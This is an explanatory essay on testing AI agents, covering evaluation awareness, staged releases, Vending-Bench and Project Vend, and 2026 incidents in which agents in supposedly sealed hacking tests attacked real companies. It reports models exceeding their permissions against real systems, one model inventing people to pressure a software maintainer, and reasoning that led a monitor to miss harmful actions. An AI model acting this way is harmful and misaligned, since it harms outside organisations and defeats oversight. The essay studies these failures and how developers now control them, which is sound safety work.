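One response is to keep raising realism until models can't tell a test from real use. If this worked, nobody would need to know how a model behaves when it suspects a test. The approach also gives testers something to measure, and Ahlqvist and colleagues show that real tool definitions and extra computation can help. But some of the newest models could still easily identify their best re-creations of ordinary coding sessions as tests, and testers will have to repeat the work as models improve.

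Souly and colleagues, however, consider it partly unavoidable that models will recognise a test from the task itself, because many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. Better tools would not make it ordinary for an AI system to retrain its own replacement. There are also no real sessions of this kind to compare with the test, so nobody could check a claim that the two are indistinguishable.

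Each view is right about a different kind of task. A shop with thousands of real refund requests can replay them, ask the model to pick out the simulated ones, and fix whatever gives those away. For a rare, high-stakes decision, a convincing environment is still useful, but a clean result needs support from other evidence. Real use is also an imperfect reference, because models can mistake real systems for simulated ones, especially if testers have told them the systems are simulated.

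One source of other evidence is how behaviour changes when a single feature of the situation changes. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, argue that such changes reveal more about a model's tendencies than the absolute rate of misbehaviour in an artificial scenario. They varied 12 features, including a threat to replace the model and the amount of irrelevant text, across 11 environments and 23 models. If $P$ is the probability of an unsanctioned action, their statistical model is

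$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \exp\bigl(b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})\bigr),$$

where each $c_i$ is the effect of feature $F_i$ and $b$ sets the general level for that model and environment. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds.

This method can still be useful despite some evaluation awareness. If suspicion halves the odds of misbehaviour in every version of a scenario, it lowers $b$ and leaves the effects of the features unchanged. The measured rate of misbehaviour would be wrong, but researchers could still learn that a threat of replacement makes misbehaviour more likely. However, the features may also change how suspicious the model is. In the institute's study, a threat of replacement generally made the Opus 4.5 version more suspicious. Comparing scenarios with and without the threat would then mix the effect of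 the threat with that of the added suspicion, so researchers also need to measure how often the model suspects a test in each version.

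## Evidence from staged releases and from tests that reached real systems

A company can also learn how an agent behaves by gradually giving it real work. Staged deployment usually has four stages, and each makes more components real.

| Stage | Users and tasks | What the agent's actions change | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Real customers, served by an employee | Nothing | None |
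| Internal use | The company's own staff | Real systems, often with few permissions | Real, mostly inside the company |
| Limited release | Selected outside customers | Real systems | Real, with limits on their size |
| Full release | Anybody, including people who want to misuse the agent | Real systems | Real |

### What shadow operation leaves out

During shadow operation, a shop employee handles each refund while the agent proposes steps that nobody carries out. The requests and records are real, so the shop may discover duplicate accounts or odd requests that its invented data lacked.

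The shop can't learn how customers and systems would respond to the agent. Suppose the agent would ask the customer for her order number, but the employee finds the order from her email address. Her next message answers the employee, so from then on the agent is working from the employee's conversation with her. The agent's refund also never changes the order's status, so the agent never faces a problem that its own action caused.

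If the agent and the employee had a 90% chance of agreeing at each step, independent of the other steps, only 48% of seven-step refunds would follow the agent's choices to the end. Those would be the cases where the agent behaved most like an employee, so shadow operation provides the least information about cases where the agent would do something new.

### From a closed track to driverless taxis

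Self-driving car companies go through similar stages. On a closed track, the car and its motion are real, but staff or dummies stand in for other road users. On public roads, the traffic is real too, but a safety driver prevents many mistakes from having consequences. That protection ends when the car operates without a driver.

Once a safety driver brakes, nobody can observe what the program would have done. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, used simulation to estimate this. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, including 65,000 without a driver. It counts 47 collisions and other contacts, but 29 of these occurred only in simulations of what would have happened if the safety driver hadn't taken over. More than half of the collision record from real roads therefore depended on assumptions about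 how the car and other road users would have behaved.

Driverless operation gives a more direct record. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same cities and found that the Waymo cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Many of the researchers work for Waymo, but the study has a comparison group, which most reports on AI agents lack. Even 56.7 million miles is too few to measure the death rate. At the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would result in about 0.7 deaths over that distance, and about half the time there would be none.

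### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. It orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines how much customers buy at each price.

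Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. Some models misjudged when a delivery would arrive, never recovered, and sent increasingly strange emails instead of running the business.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, and the shop lost money. The customers, goods and money were real. The suppliers were only partly real, because Andon Labs received the agent's emails to wholesalers and acted as the wholesalers.

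Most of the failures that the simulation had not shown involved *customers*. Simulated customers could only buy or not buy, while Anthropic's staff could write to the agent. They talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, and got it to stock metal cubes, which it sold below cost. The agent also made a mistake with *money*, telling customers to pay into an account it had invented. Vending-Bench credits sales automatically, so an agent can't make that mistake there. The experiment provides little evidence about *suppliers*, since the agent never dealt with independent ones.

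The simulation showed that agents can lose track of reality over a long run. This also happened in the real shop, where the agent claimed for a time to be a person who would wear a blazer and tie to deliver orders.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase. The shop used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools and another agent as its manager, and it expanded to New York and London. Losing weeks became rare. Anthropic credits much of this to procedures that made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. But staff could still mislead the agent. They persuaded it that a vote had made one of them the shop's chief executive, and it was ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price until somebody pointed out that US law bans such contracts.

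Vending-Bench and Project Vend differed in their models, products and tools as well as their customers, so comparing them is not a swap experiment. Anthropic's staff also enjoyed tricking the agent, so ordinary customers might have caused fewer losses. Andon Labs still learned from the shop what to add to the simulation, and Vending-Bench 2 includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

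### Simulated targets and a real internet

In Project Vend, everyone knew the shop was real. Between July and September 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents had entered real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be sealed off.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a made-up network and find a hidden piece of information. In the Claude tests, the company, its network and its staff were meant to be simulated. The model was told that it had no internet access, but because of a configuration error it could reach the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four such incidents, which involved seven runs.

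| Model | What was real | How the model interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software repository and 15 systems that installed the model's malicious package | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Outside systems, one of which it entered | A copy of the internet, until it realised its mistake and stopped |
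| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Other organisations' systems | Part of the exercise |

The tests had other faults besides the open connection. The instructions never specified which systems the model was allowed to attack, and some models couldn't reach or solve the intended target. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended.

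In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had been following instructions that falsely described their surroundings. In September, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. It now thinks that they interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task.

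Part of the evidence comes from an experiment. The researchers restarted Opus 4.7 from points in the original run and changed what it read.

| Added evidence | Share of re-runs in which the model still engaged with the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23%, nearly always only to read |
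| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of this made almost no difference, but telling it that it had no permission did make a difference. For this model, the most harmful omission in the test may have been a clear statement of what it was allowed to attack, which would take almost no effort to add.

Mythos 5 behaved differently. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, but making them look more real hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. So its stated belief doesn't fully explain what it did. Anthropic suggests that training may contribute to such beliefs, because many training environments are simulations and a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

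The model's reasoning also misled a monitor. When Anthropic later tried one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and their results. The monitor had apparently treated the model's claim that nothing was real as true.

### Google, Meta and a test with deliberate internet access

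The same testing company, Irregular, was involved in similar cases at Google and Meta. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. As before, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the internet was available by mistake. Gemini stopped when it realised that the companies were real. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google found no damage and did not consider this misalignment.

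Meta's Muse Spark also entered another company's systems after a configuration error gave it internet access, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). These accounts are much less detailed than Anthropic's, and neither company has published experiments like those on Opus 4.7. Google's conclusion about alignment therefore rests on weaker public evidence.

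The July incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was different because the institute had connected its test to the internet on purpose. Agents needed to download tools, and the institute wanted to measure what they could do with a human attacker's resources. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

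The danger came from the realistic part of the test, its internet connection. The practice network contained nobody to deceive, but the connection brought in real people. It also let one run affect others when an agent left accounts and instructions on a public website and later agents found and used them.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The difference between the models may be less clear than it looks, because the usual calculations assume independent runs and some of these agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

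### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

One incident is enough to show that a model may attack a real company if its instructions falsely describe the internet as a simulation. But a few incidents can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, or which fault in the test mattered most.

Anthropic initially found six affected runs among 141,006 in which Claude might have had internet access, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't apply to deployed agents, because the tests told the models to attack something and the safeguards that normally block such requests were off. The count also combines different tasks, and a model is less likely to look elsewhere when its task is solvable. To measure the effect of the open connection, researchers would need to compare these runs with runs of the same tasks, under the same instructions, in a properly sealed environment.

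A single run can also give the wrong impression of a model. In July, Anthropic noted that its newest model was the only one of the three to stop after recognising a real target, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. When Anthropic later restarted that run from the point where the model had stopped, the model stopped again only about 5.5% of the time, so its good behaviour in the original run had been mostly luck.

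Disclosure is also selective, because companies report only the incidents they find and choose to publish. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's staff learned that their models had broken out of a test for a second time only when the software platform Hugging Face disclosed an attack. Google confirmed its cases after a newspaper reported them. The number of known incidents per company therefore depends partly on how hard each company looked, and a company that reports none may have searched less.

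The incidents a company finds depend on which transcripts it searches. Anthropic's July review missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. This makes it less likely that Anthropic has many such cases still undiscovered, but it is little evidence about other companies. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

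### Recreating an incident in a simulation

Researchers can run a simulation of an incident many times. Anthropic rebuilt the capture-the-flag situation with a simulated internet and no solution within the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is much too large to be due to chance.

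These percentages don't carry over directly to real systems. The model that ran the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users create such situations. More fundamentally, the model in the original incident mistook the real internet for a simulation, but that belief is correct in the recreated version. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after describing the environment as simulated, so the test can't show whether they would make the same mistake about a real one.

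Restarting the original runs with newer models keeps the real evidence, but each model has to continue another model's work. Opus 5 backed away every time at the chosen point in the Mythos 5 run, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 run and almost never in the research model's run. A team that used only one of these incidents could have reached very different conclusions about Opus 5 depending on which one it used.

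The incidents revealed a gap in the pre-release tests, in which Mythos 5 had scored similarly to an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that combined an unsolvable task with mixed signs of whether the environment was real, but it has since added one. AISI has also built a simulated test of the behaviour it saw in July, and reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in it more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

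### A practice network without defenders

Most tests of hacking ability stay inside a simulation, which leaves open what success there implies about real networks. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models attacked the institute's hardest practice network. The network had stronger security than earlier ones, and its builders had not planted a way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

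Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The model's true success rate on this network could be as low as about 74% given these results, but even at that rate it can do the task reliably. However, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model extra access at the start.

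The missing defenders could make a large difference. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps that might raise an alarm, and a security team has an independent 10% chance of stopping the attacker at each one. An agent that always succeeds without defenders would then succeed only about 12% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the real effect could be smaller if the agent learned to act more discreetly. AISI has noted that its practice networks lack active defenders, defensive software and penalties for triggering alerts. An agent in such a test has no reason to be discreet, so the test can't show whether it is able to act discreetly.

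The extra access is a separate problem because the test measured only the chance of finishing the attack once that access had been gained. The chance of compromising a network from outside is that chance multiplied by the chance of gaining the access. Unlike the missing defenders, this problem is easy to correct, because the institute can remove the error and run the test again.

Despite these faults, the test shows that the models can find a route through a fairly secure network that nobody designed for them. The advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol should also hold if all the models started with the same access. But the faults mean that a 100% success rate in the test does not predict how often the models would succeed against a company with a security team.

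Real networks are not necessarily harder to attack than practice ones. The practice network was deliberately secure, whereas some of the companies in the Claude incidents had weak passwords or unprotected systems. When Anthropic contacted the organisations in July, the two it reached had not noticed the intrusion. A realistic test should therefore include defenders of varying quality, some of whom miss the attack.

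The distinction affects release decisions. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of hacking ability partly in terms of attacks on "hardened real-world critical systems". Results from a practice network can help judge whether a model has reached that level, but evidence from real products is useful too. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none at the highest level. These tests used real software without putting a working organisation at risk, but they did not include the people who would defend it.

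### How developers now control each stage

The incidents happened before staged release began, and the models ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Developers have therefore started to treat testing as a stage that needs limits. In August, OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). AISI now requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access and is adding monitors that can block an action during a test.

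OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes two required reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. OpenAI also prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for the next step. The company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

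Such controls limit the damage if a test's conclusion is wrong, but they also change what the developer can learn from the stage. If a monitor blocks an agent's first attempt to leave the test environment, the developer learns that the agent tried to leave but not whether it would have stopped by itself. Similarly, when a safety driver brakes, the developer can't see what the car would have done.

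Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In June it released to the public Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

The limited release could show how well the model worked on real companies' code, which no invented program can fully represent. It could show much less about misuse, because Anthropic had chosen participants who wanted to protect their systems. The public release brought in people who might try to get around the safeguards. It also changed the system being tested, because some of their requests went to a different model.
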